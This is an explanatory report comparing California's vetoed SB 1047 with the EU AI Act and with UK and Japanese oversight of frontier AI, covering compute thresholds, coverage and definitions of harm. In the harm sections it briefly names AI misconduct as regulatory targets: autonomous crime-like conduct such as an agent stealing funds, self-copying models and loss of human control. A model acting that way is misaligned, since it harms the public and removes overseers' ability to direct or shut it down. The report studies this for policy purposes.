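# The EU AI Act and UK and Japanese Oversight of Frontier AI Compared with California's SB 1047

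## The four regimes and their legal standing

California's Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have placed safety duties on the developers of the most expensive AI models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never became law. People who argue about AI regulation still refer to it because its fairly short text included most of the tools that legislators have debated since: a written safety plan before training, a way to shut a model down, outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

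The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan have addressed the same problem by other means. The EU has a binding law, the AI Act. The UK has a government institute that tests models but has no legal power over the companies that make them. Japan has guidelines for business and a statute that promotes AI and carries no fines. A developer in San Francisco can offer one model in all of these places, but the legal force of each government's expectations varies greatly.

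### Models, computing power and weights

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which developers call weights or parameters. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as passed by the California Legislature, defines a weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through it. The developer measures the error in the model's outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this process an enormous number of times.

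Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually written as a power of ten followed by FLOP, short for floating-point operations. SB 1047 had a threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and the AI Act has one at 10^25, a tenth as much. For a sense of scale, SB 1047 defines a "computing cluster" as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The smallest cluster that fits this definition, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. An actual training run on that cluster would take longer because real machines never reach their theoretical maximum.

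A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI systems mostly did one job. Capabilities advance quickly, so a frontier model from 2024 is no longer near the frontier at the end of 2026. This makes the term hard to use in a statute, which needs a threshold that companies can check themselves against. Training compute has become the common proxy for capability because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when no one can yet test the model's capabilities.

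The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of an early version of SB 1047, describes fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights by training it further on new data. This usually takes a small fraction of the original computing power. A law firm might fine-tune a model to improve its legal drafting, while someone else might do so to remove the refusals that the same model's developer built in.

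Whether outsiders can do that freely depends on who holds the weights. Many developers keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, people can download the weights and run the model on their own machines. The developer can't recall those copies or shut them down, which is a problem for any rule that assumes a company stays in control of what it has made.

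### Binding law and soft law

Binding law creates duties that a court or regulator can enforce, for instance with fines or orders. Soft law consists of official guidance and commitments that no court or regulator can enforce directly, such as a ministry's guidelines for companies or a company's promise to let a government institute test its next model. A developer that ignores soft law has not broken the law, but companies often follow it anyway. Their customers may ask about it, or they may hope that good behavior will keep stricter rules away.

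A document's title does not reliably show whether companies can be penalized for ignoring it. Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act like any other statute, yet a company faces no penalty for disregarding the government's advice under it.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and providers of general-purpose models can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited. It adds that they give no presumption of conformity, under which authorities would treat a company as compliant unless someone showed that it wasn't. Providers may rely on a code that has passed an official assessment of its adequacy. But the enforceable duty is in the Act itself, and a provider that declines to sign the code must still meet that duty some other way.

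### SB 1047 from introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended the bill considerably before it reached the governor in September, and some of the arguments about it concern provisions they had removed.

In the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April, a developer had to decide before training whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as enabling someone to make a weapon of mass destruction. The developer had to certify the determination under penalty of perjury and send it to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A developer that could not make the determination had to put safeguards in place before training.

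The full Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 and sent it to the Assembly. By June the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, a limit that the April version lacked. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, proposed to delete the exemption for models that a developer could vouch for in advance and to place the Frontier Model Division under a five-member board. The committee staff defended the bill, calling its requirements "not onerous" and stressing that it created no licensing system. They also said it was aimed at models so advanced that none was yet known to exist.

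The bill was weakened most in August. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), an online record of the bill and its successive texts, shows that the Frontier Model Division was removed and that the certification under penalty of perjury became a statement of compliance to California's Attorney General. In June, the safety plan had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The final text refers instead to a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing one. An assurance sounds like a promise about the outcome, while reasonable care is a test from negligence law that asks whether the developer behaved as a careful one would. But the August changes also made yearly independent audits start sooner, in 2026 instead of 2028.

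The Assembly passed this version on 28 August by 48 votes to 16. Because the Assembly had amended the bill, the Senate had to vote again, and it agreed to the changes on 29 August by 30 votes to 9. Only one senator had voted against the bill in the spring.

The advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice sponsored the bill, and some smaller technology companies and labor organizations supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, arguing that it would entrench the largest developers and add to a patchwork of inconsistent rules.

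Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His letter to the Senate, *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), notes that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill sorted models by size and cost instead of by how people use them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). CalChamber (2024), the state chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

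California's legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. In August, the bill had received enough votes to meet that threshold in the Senate but not in the Assembly. The legislature did not override the veto. Exactly a year after the veto, on 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower law on the same subject.

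### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive only sets goals that each state must write into its own law. National governments still have duties under the Act, such as naming the authorities that will supervise companies and adopting rules on penalties. The amended text, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

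That scope clause lists systems and models separately, and the Act has separate rules for each. One part regulates uses of AI. It bans a short list of practices, requires companies to tell people about certain AI-generated content and interactions, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These systems do sensitive work, such as biometric identification or sorting job applicants, or serve as safety components in products that EU safety law already covers. National authorities do most of the supervision for this part. The other part regulates general-purpose AI models themselves, however they are later used, and adds duties for the most capable ones. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises it.

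Only the part of the AI Act on general-purpose models resembles SB 1047. The California bill had no equivalent of the Act's high-risk rules, and it would have placed no duties on a hospital or employer that merely used a large model. Much of the news about the Act concerns the high-risk rules, so people can easily bring facts about those rules into the comparison by mistake, most often facts about the timetable.

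The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its provisions start to apply in stages. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, staff training in AI ("AI literacy"), first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the rules already in application, including those on general-purpose models |
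| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for sensitive uses (Annex III of the Act) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) |

The last two dates are new. The high-risk duties for sensitive uses were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed postponing both in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus package, and the resulting Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. According to the regulation's preamble, the duties were postponed because the technical standards for companies to follow were late, as was the setting up of the national authorities meant to supervise them.

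The duties do not apply to a high-risk system already on the market before its new compliance date unless its design later changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

None of this postponed the rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists them, along with the first bans, among the provisions that already apply. From August 2025 to August 2026, the rules were binding on providers, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, and that these powers cover OpenAI and Anthropic.

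### The United Kingdom

The UK has no statute on frontier AI. Since a March 2023 white paper, government policy has been to leave AI to existing regulators, each applying the law of its own field. The data protection authority covers personal data, the financial regulator covers banks, and the medicines regulator covers medical devices. This can work reasonably well for uses of AI, but none of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether a new general-purpose model is safe enough to release, which is where SB 1047 would have applied.

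The UK's body for frontier AI is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, and advise ministers. It is not a regulator. It needs a developer's agreement to access a model, and it cannot order a developer to do anything. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful agents, and describes it as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

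Those calls have had some effect. On 12 October 2026 the government announced a set of measures against AI risks in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026). That day the minister for AI, Narayan, gave a speech on the same theme at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the plans include changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

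Days later, the government proposed a stronger measure, a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, summarizes the clause as very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever in the world the companies are. Smith is wary of the idea, and "very broad" is a critic's description. But even on a milder reading, the clause would fundamentally change the UK's position, because the government would have a legal right to access that now depends on companies' agreement.

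The UK regime remains a proposal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, found the government struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and even on which risks they should address.

The best evidence of where UK law stood in late autumn 2026 is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. It lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. Among the missing measures are statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of safety claims, mandatory incident reporting, a power to stop, and protection for whistleblowers. SB 1047 had a provision on each of these five subjects two years earlier. The committee can only make recommendations, which the government is free to reject.

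### Japan

Japan began with soft law. In April 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the non-binding AI Guidelines for Business, which merged several earlier sets of guidelines. The guidelines describe what responsible companies should do when they develop AI, provide it in products and services, or use it in their work.

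A statute followed a year later, the Act on the Promotion of Research and Development and the Utilization of AI-Related Technologies, usually called the AI Promotion Act in English. The Cabinet Office's summary, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, begins with the concerns that Japan lags in developing and using AI and that many of its citizens feel uneasy about the risks. The Act is meant to promote innovation while addressing those risks. SB 1047's findings also praised AI's benefits, but its operative text was overwhelmingly about preventing catastrophe, whereas Japanese legislators put more weight on promoting AI.

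Parliament enacted the law in May 2025. The government promulgated it on 4 June, when some provisions took effect. The rest took effect on 1 September 2025, including those setting up the AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet-level body that coordinates national AI policy.

Most of the firm obligations in Japan's Act fall on the government, which has to plan, coordinate and support research. Officials may also investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance and advice. Companies are expected to cooperate. If one refuses, officials can advise it again, but the Act doesn't authorize them to impose fines or issue orders. In practice, the Act therefore affects developers in Japan much as soft law would, though the government now plans to add penalties.

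Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024 (Japan AISI). Like its British counterpart, it evaluates models and publishes guidance but is not a regulator.

| Regime | Instrument | Legal force | Responsible body | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 1047 | None; would have been binding state law | Attorney General and a Board of Frontier Models, had it passed into law | Vetoed 29 September 2024; SB 53 signed a year later |
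| EU | AI Act | Binding | AI Office for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for uses | Model rules enforceable since 2 August 2026; high-risk duties due in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| UK | Existing sector laws; voluntary testing of frontier models | Binding within each sector; none specific to frontier models | Sector regulators; UK AISI, without legal powers | Inspection and testing powers proposed in October 2026 |
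| Japan | AI Guidelines for Business; AI Promotion Act | Soft law; statute without penalties | Ministries and the AI Strategic Headquarters; Japan AISI for evaluation | Both in effect; penalties planned |

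## Which models and companies are covered

A law aimed at the most dangerous AI models needs a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. California and the EU both chose training compute. UK law sets no threshold. In Japan, a government working group proposed in November 2026 to select models by their capabilities and how much people in Japan use them, but it has not yet set a numerical threshold for either.

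### SB 1047's double test

SB 1047 would have applied to developers of "covered models". Under the text that the California Legislature passed, a newly trained model would have been covered if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million. Lower thresholds applied to models made by fine-tuning a covered model.

Under the bill, the developer would make a reasonable estimate of the training cost using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company that owned its data centers or had negotiated a discount therefore couldn't use its own lower costs to stay under $100 million, and a later fall in prices would not have exempted a model that the bill already covered. Salaries and data didn't count towards the total.

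The bill did not require a covered model to be general-purpose. A model trained only on protein sequences would have counted if it was big and expensive enough, whereas the EU's model rules would not cover it.

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to reset the compute threshold by regulation by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency had to consider similar thresholds in federal law and how much compute had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, the bill's term for the catastrophes it was meant to prevent. It also had to hear from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. If it missed the deadline, the 10^26 figure stayed in force until it acted.

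The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which was set in the statute and adjusted only for inflation in California, starting in 2026. The agency could therefore exclude models by raising the compute threshold as far as it liked, but lowering it would not bring in any model that cost less than $100 million.

### The AI Act's presumption

The AI Act's rules for models start at a much lower level of training compute than SB 1047's. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rough indicator that a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions, since a model above that threshold can be narrow and one below it can be versatile. Providers of general-purpose models have basic duties, mostly about documentation and copyright. The safety duties comparable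 to SB 1047's apply only to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which includes this summer's amendments, lists two ways a model can enter that category. The model may have "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or the Commission may decide that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise.

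A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Providers should usually know well ahead. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that, according to the Act's preamble, training takes considerable planning, including setting aside computing power in advance.

In its notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties stop applying once the Commission informs the provider. If it disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The final text of SB 1047 had no such exemption, so it covered any developer whose model met both tests, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

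Unlike SB 1047, the AI Act also lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the number of users, scalability and access to tools as examples. A small model that millions of people use, or one connected to software that lets it act by itself, could therefore come under the same duties as a much larger one.

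Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. It would do so by delegated act, which changes details of an EU law without new legislation. Governments and researchers have been asking the Commission to use this power since at least the summer of 2025. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision.

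In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year and reported that work on the systemic-risk criteria had become a lower priority. Two months later, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set the threshold at 10^25.

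### Coverage without a number

The UK has no legal threshold for which models are covered. UK AISI chooses which models to test, subject to the developer's agreement. It can test a small model that looks worrying, or skip a large one that doesn't, without a change in the law. But a developer that declines to give the institute access to its model is not covered at all.

Japan's AI Guidelines for Business have the widest coverage because they address every business that handles AI, from a frontier laboratory to a hotel with a booking chatbot. This breadth is easier to accept because the guidelines are non-binding. The prospect of penalties has led the government to consider exactly who should face them.

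A Japanese Cabinet Office working group reviewing the AI Promotion Act circulated an outline on 18 November 2026. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026) reports that the group wants to decide coverage by capability and by domestic use. On capability, it would include only providers of AI that could play a central part in causing grave harm. The harms it has in mind are cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, nuclear or similar weapons, and serious disruption caused by AI behaving unexpectedly. It is considering excluding services whose design keeps the risk low, such as those specialized for one purpose.

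The other condition is "a certain level" of use in Japan. The group justified this condition by arguing that a domestic law should reach only services that could do serious damage in Japan, and that a company should be able to recognize that it has legal duties there. The group was also reluctant to give the same duties to a company that merely builds another firm's model into its own product, because the model's provider is better placed to make that model safe.

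The outline contains no figure for either condition, though a week earlier the group had seen a table comparing the training-compute thresholds of 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in American state laws. "A certain level" of use could mean ten thousand people or ten million. For the capability condition, a developer can't test for dangerous capabilities until it has a model, so unless the final version includes a proxy, a company might not know whether the law covers its model until after training. That would make the criteria less clear and predictable than the group wanted.

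### A worked example

A common rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which developers split text. The factor is six because, for every token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce an output, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

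Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold, so the provider would have to notify the Commission. The training run would pass 10^25 operations a little over a quarter of the way through, but the provider could calculate this before training began. The same model is far outside SB 1047, at just over a third of 10^26. With the same data, it would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach 10^26. The example is similar to Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, for which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

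Training a model with 10^26 operations would take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. With 50,000 chips, that is about 58 days. These figures assume that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which allows for the time chips spend waiting for data.

At a cloud price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $139 million. At $1.40, it costs $97 million. A model a hair above 10^26 operations would be covered by SB 1047 at the higher price and exempt at the lower one, though nothing about the model itself has changed. The dividing line is about $1.44. Below that price, the dollar test takes over from the compute test, and the smallest run that the bill would cover gets steadily larger:

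| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run that SB 1047 would cover |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | just over 10^26 |
| $1.40 | $97 million | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.70 | $49 million | 2.06 × 10^26 |

Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones because both lower the price per operation. A 28% fall from the $2 starting point is enough to bring the cost of 10^26 operations down to $100 million. Inflation would have worked in the same direction, because a 3% rise in consumer prices would have raised the limit to $103 million.

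The example also shows how little the Government Operations Agency could have done about this. At $1.40 per chip-hour, lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would not have covered any more newly trained models, because every model between the two thresholds would have cost less than $100 million. This makes sense if the purpose was to spare companies without much money. But the dollar test would have become worse at identifying dangerous models every year, because a model doesn't become safer when computing gets cheaper.

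### How many models pass each threshold

SB 1047 would probably have covered no existing models when it was vetoed. *Empires of Exceptionalism*, Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's critical comparison of the bill with the AI Act, notes that no existing model met the bill's requirements and that some critics therefore expected it to have no practical effect. That would have changed within a few months, because xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates at more than 10^26 operations, came out in February 2025.

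Outsiders have to estimate these figures because many developers don't publish them. In a count from mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models at or above 10^25, and another 22 that it thought were below the threshold but couldn't rule out. Where possible, its researchers calculated compute from parameters and data, as in the example above, or from the number of chips and the length of training. For other models, they inferred it from scores on standard tests. When they tried this last method on models whose compute they knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, an error that can easily put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

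A newer count doesn't fit well with that one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report on American and international rules, cites Epoch AI figures as of May 2026 that list three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. That total is smaller than Epoch AI's total a year earlier, although the number of large models has certainly not fallen. Epoch AI's mid-2025 table also put GPT-4.5 below 10^26, at 6.4 × 10^25, and Claude Opus 4 above it, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Nobody outside the companies knows how many models are above either threshold, so the published counts are better read as minimums, especially for recent models whose developers disclose little.

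The forecasts all show the number of models above the compute thresholds rising steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the Centre for the Governance of AI's website, estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

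In Epoch AI's central scenario, the compute of the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year, so a fixed threshold soon falls far behind the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4, which led the field in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, and runs of that scale are now routine. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete more than 20 of them in a month. The EU's threshold is therefore coming to cover most serious models, not only the most advanced.

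### The veto message and the case for compute

In his veto message, Newsom raised two objections to SB 1047's thresholds. First, he wrote that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Second, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", as quoted by CSIS, and that a law that ignored them could give the public a false sense of security.

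The objection that rules should target how AI is used is sound for many of the harms people worry about. If an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, the harm depends on how the employer uses it, and a small model can discriminate as much as a large one. The AI Act's high-risk rules follow this logic.

Newsom's argument for regulating AI by its use is much less convincing for the catastrophes that SB 1047 was about. Somebody who wants help with a biological weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, which is not in a high-risk setting by any usual definition. A general-purpose model also has no particular use when its developer trains it, so a rule based on use can't classify the model until it is released. The EU has the most elaborate use-based AI rules of the four regimes, and its legislators still added a separate set for large models. Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 also weakens his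 argument. According to METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, that law keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the test of training cost with one of the developer's revenue.

The objection about size has held up better. For years, each new GPT model used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-5 broke that pattern in the summer of 2025, when continuing it would have required about 10^27 operations. A few months earlier, OpenAI had released the very large GPT-4.5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, thinks OpenAI itself considered that model worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

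The Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU threshold. When Epoch AI checked its estimation method, it found that it would have estimated 1.5 × 10^25 from the model's test scores alone, which is above the threshold. A threshold for training compute also leaves out the extra computing that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do when they answer a question, which accounts for part of their performance.

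Capabilities also spread quickly beyond the leading companies. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. That model may still be large, but a threshold high enough to cover only the leaders would cover a given capability for a matter of months before others had it too.

Even so, compute is the only one of these measures that a developer knows before training. It correlates loosely with performance, and a compute threshold doesn't affect the great majority of companies, which never train models on this scale. The threshold only has to work as a first filter. A developer whose model exceeds it must then find out whether the model is dangerous, using tests that can examine the model itself.

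False alarms are acceptable in a filter like this, at least if the extra work for a harmless model is modest. Misses are more serious, because nobody has to test a model that falls below the line. The EU's design is clearly better than SB 1047's here, because the Commission can designate a small model that worries it and exempt a large one that doesn't. CSIS suggests that even a slower version of this power, which California's legislators considered for SB 53 and dropped, might have eased Newsom's concerns. How well the EU's version works will depend on whether the Commission notices risky small models in time.

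It is also unclear whether a compute threshold should go down or up as training becomes more efficient. SB 1047 directed the state agency to keep the definition focused on models that pose a significant risk of critical harm. If training a model that can help with a weapon once took 10^26 operations and later takes 10^25, that standard is a reason to lower the threshold. The AI Act is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day. As those models are trained with more compute, a model at 10^25 is no longer among them, which is a reason to raise the threshold, as France and Germany want.

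Both positions are reasonable, but they reflect different worries. A higher threshold is easy to defend if the main worry is unknown abilities, because people have used models of GPT-4's class for years and regulators have a fair idea of what they can do. It is harder to defend if the worry is a specific ability, since a cheap model that can help plan an attack on a power grid is just as dangerous when a better model exists. The Commission has so far left the threshold unchanged, which avoids the question but gives the AI Office more models to supervise every year.

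### Developers in other countries

SB 1047 defined a developer as any "person" (an individual, company or other nongovernmental organization) that carried out the initial training of a covered model. The definition had no location requirement. On paper, a company in London or Hangzhou had the same duties as one in San Francisco, whether or not it had customers in California. Those duties started before training began.

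SB 1047's reach would have been narrower in practice. A California court can hear a case only if the defendant has some connection to the state, such as sales to people there, and the US Constitution limits how far one state can regulate conduct elsewhere. California could probably have enforced the bill against foreign developers with customers in the state, but probably not against those without. This limit would have mattered less because so many of the leading developers are in California.

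The AI Act's model rules apply once a provider first makes a model available in the EU. The European Commission counts a model as available if it is offered through downloads, a cloud service, an API or integration into an app. A provider outside the EU must generally appoint a representative in the EU before making a model available there. Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer can legally avoid these rules by staying out of the EU market or withdrawing from it, though withdrawal would be expensive.

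In Japan, the working group's outline would cover foreign services on the same terms as domestic ones once they reach the required level of use. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, had told the group that rules which missed foreign services would put the burden on firms that take precautions at home. Google had asked for the same safety standards for all companies, whatever their size, country of origin or policy on open weights. According to 日本時事新聞, the outline also records that some companies did not cooperate when the government investigated under the current law. It does not name them or give their nationality.

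The UK's existing regulators can act against foreign companies where the law in their field allows it, while UK AISI needs a developer's consent, wherever the developer is based. The government's proposed inspection clause would be a more abrupt change than anything planned in Japan because it would apply to AI companies anywhere in the world.

These differences matter most for a model that a company trains and then uses only in-house. SB 1047 would have covered such a model before training began and required the developer to assess it before using it for anything beyond training and evaluation. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market only if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. Japan's outline is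 aimed at companies that provide AI services, so it probably would not cover a model used only in-house, however capable the model was.

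## Which harms the rules address

SB 1047 covered only catastrophes, and Japan's planned rules cover only a few kinds of grave harm. The AI Act covers these dangers as well as threats to people's rights, and it has separate rules for harms from particular uses of AI, such as hiring.

### Critical harm in SB 1047

Most of SB 1047's safety duties depended on the term "critical harm". The duty of reasonable care extended to "materially enabling" such a harm, so the bill covered a model that helps a person do damage as well as one that does the damage itself. The final text from the California Legislature lists four kinds of critical harm:

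- Someone creates or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties.
- Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and the model either carries out the attacks or gives precise instructions for them.
- A model acting with limited human oversight causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, through conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The crime must be one in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence.
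- Other grave harms to public safety and security occur that are of comparable severity.

SB 1047 doesn't define "mass casualties", whereas SB 53 later set a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. SB 1047's item on weapons doesn't set an amount of damage that would qualify either, so a radiological device that made a city center unusable for years but killed few people would be covered only if it counted as a harm of comparable severity.

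The bill's item on crime-like conduct covers acts by a model that would be serious crimes if a human committed them. Serious crimes usually require a state of mind, and no court has a settled way to decide whether a model has one, so the bill applies the human standard instead. The item would cover an AI agent that stole $500 million from bank accounts, but not a trading program that lost the same sum on bad but legal bets.

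Legislators changed two of these items after June 2024. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed that month counted a model's autonomous conduct only if it amounted to a serious or violent felony. The final text covers more crimes. It also narrows the cyberattack item by requiring the model to conduct the attack or give precise instructions for it, so an attack for which a model only wrote convincing phishing emails might not count.

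One of the bill's three exclusions covers harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so a developer would not be responsible for a model that repeated a chemistry textbook. This exclusion is harder to apply when a model collects scattered facts, puts them in order and helps a user fix mistakes. Each fact may be public even though no public source contains the whole plan, and the bill doesn't specify whether a court should consider the individual facts or the plan. The exclusion applies only to information, so it would not cover a model that carried out an attack itself.

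Another exclusion covers harm caused by a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to that software's ability to do harm. For example, if criminals used a model to translate the menus of a hacking tool that already worked, the model's developer would not be responsible for harm done with the tool. The last exclusion covers harms that the developer did not cause or materially enable by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

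### Systemic risk in the EU

The AI Act's equivalent term is "systemic risk", which the European Commission's *Article 3* defines by three requirements. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, due to either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models.

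This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss. It also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, which SB 1047's definition leaves out. A passage of the Act's preamble, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, gives examples ranging from major accidents and models that copy themselves to disinformation and harmful bias.

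The definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which narrows it considerably. A harm that a small, old model can cause just as easily is hard to describe as specific to the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter wanted the Commission to confirm this reading publicly. Their statement appears with the chapter's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

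The Code names four risks that every provider following the chapter must assess:

| Risk named in the Code | What it covers | Closest match in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making attacks or accidents much easier to cause or much worse | Weapons that result in mass casualties |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Crime-like conduct under limited oversight |
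| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure |
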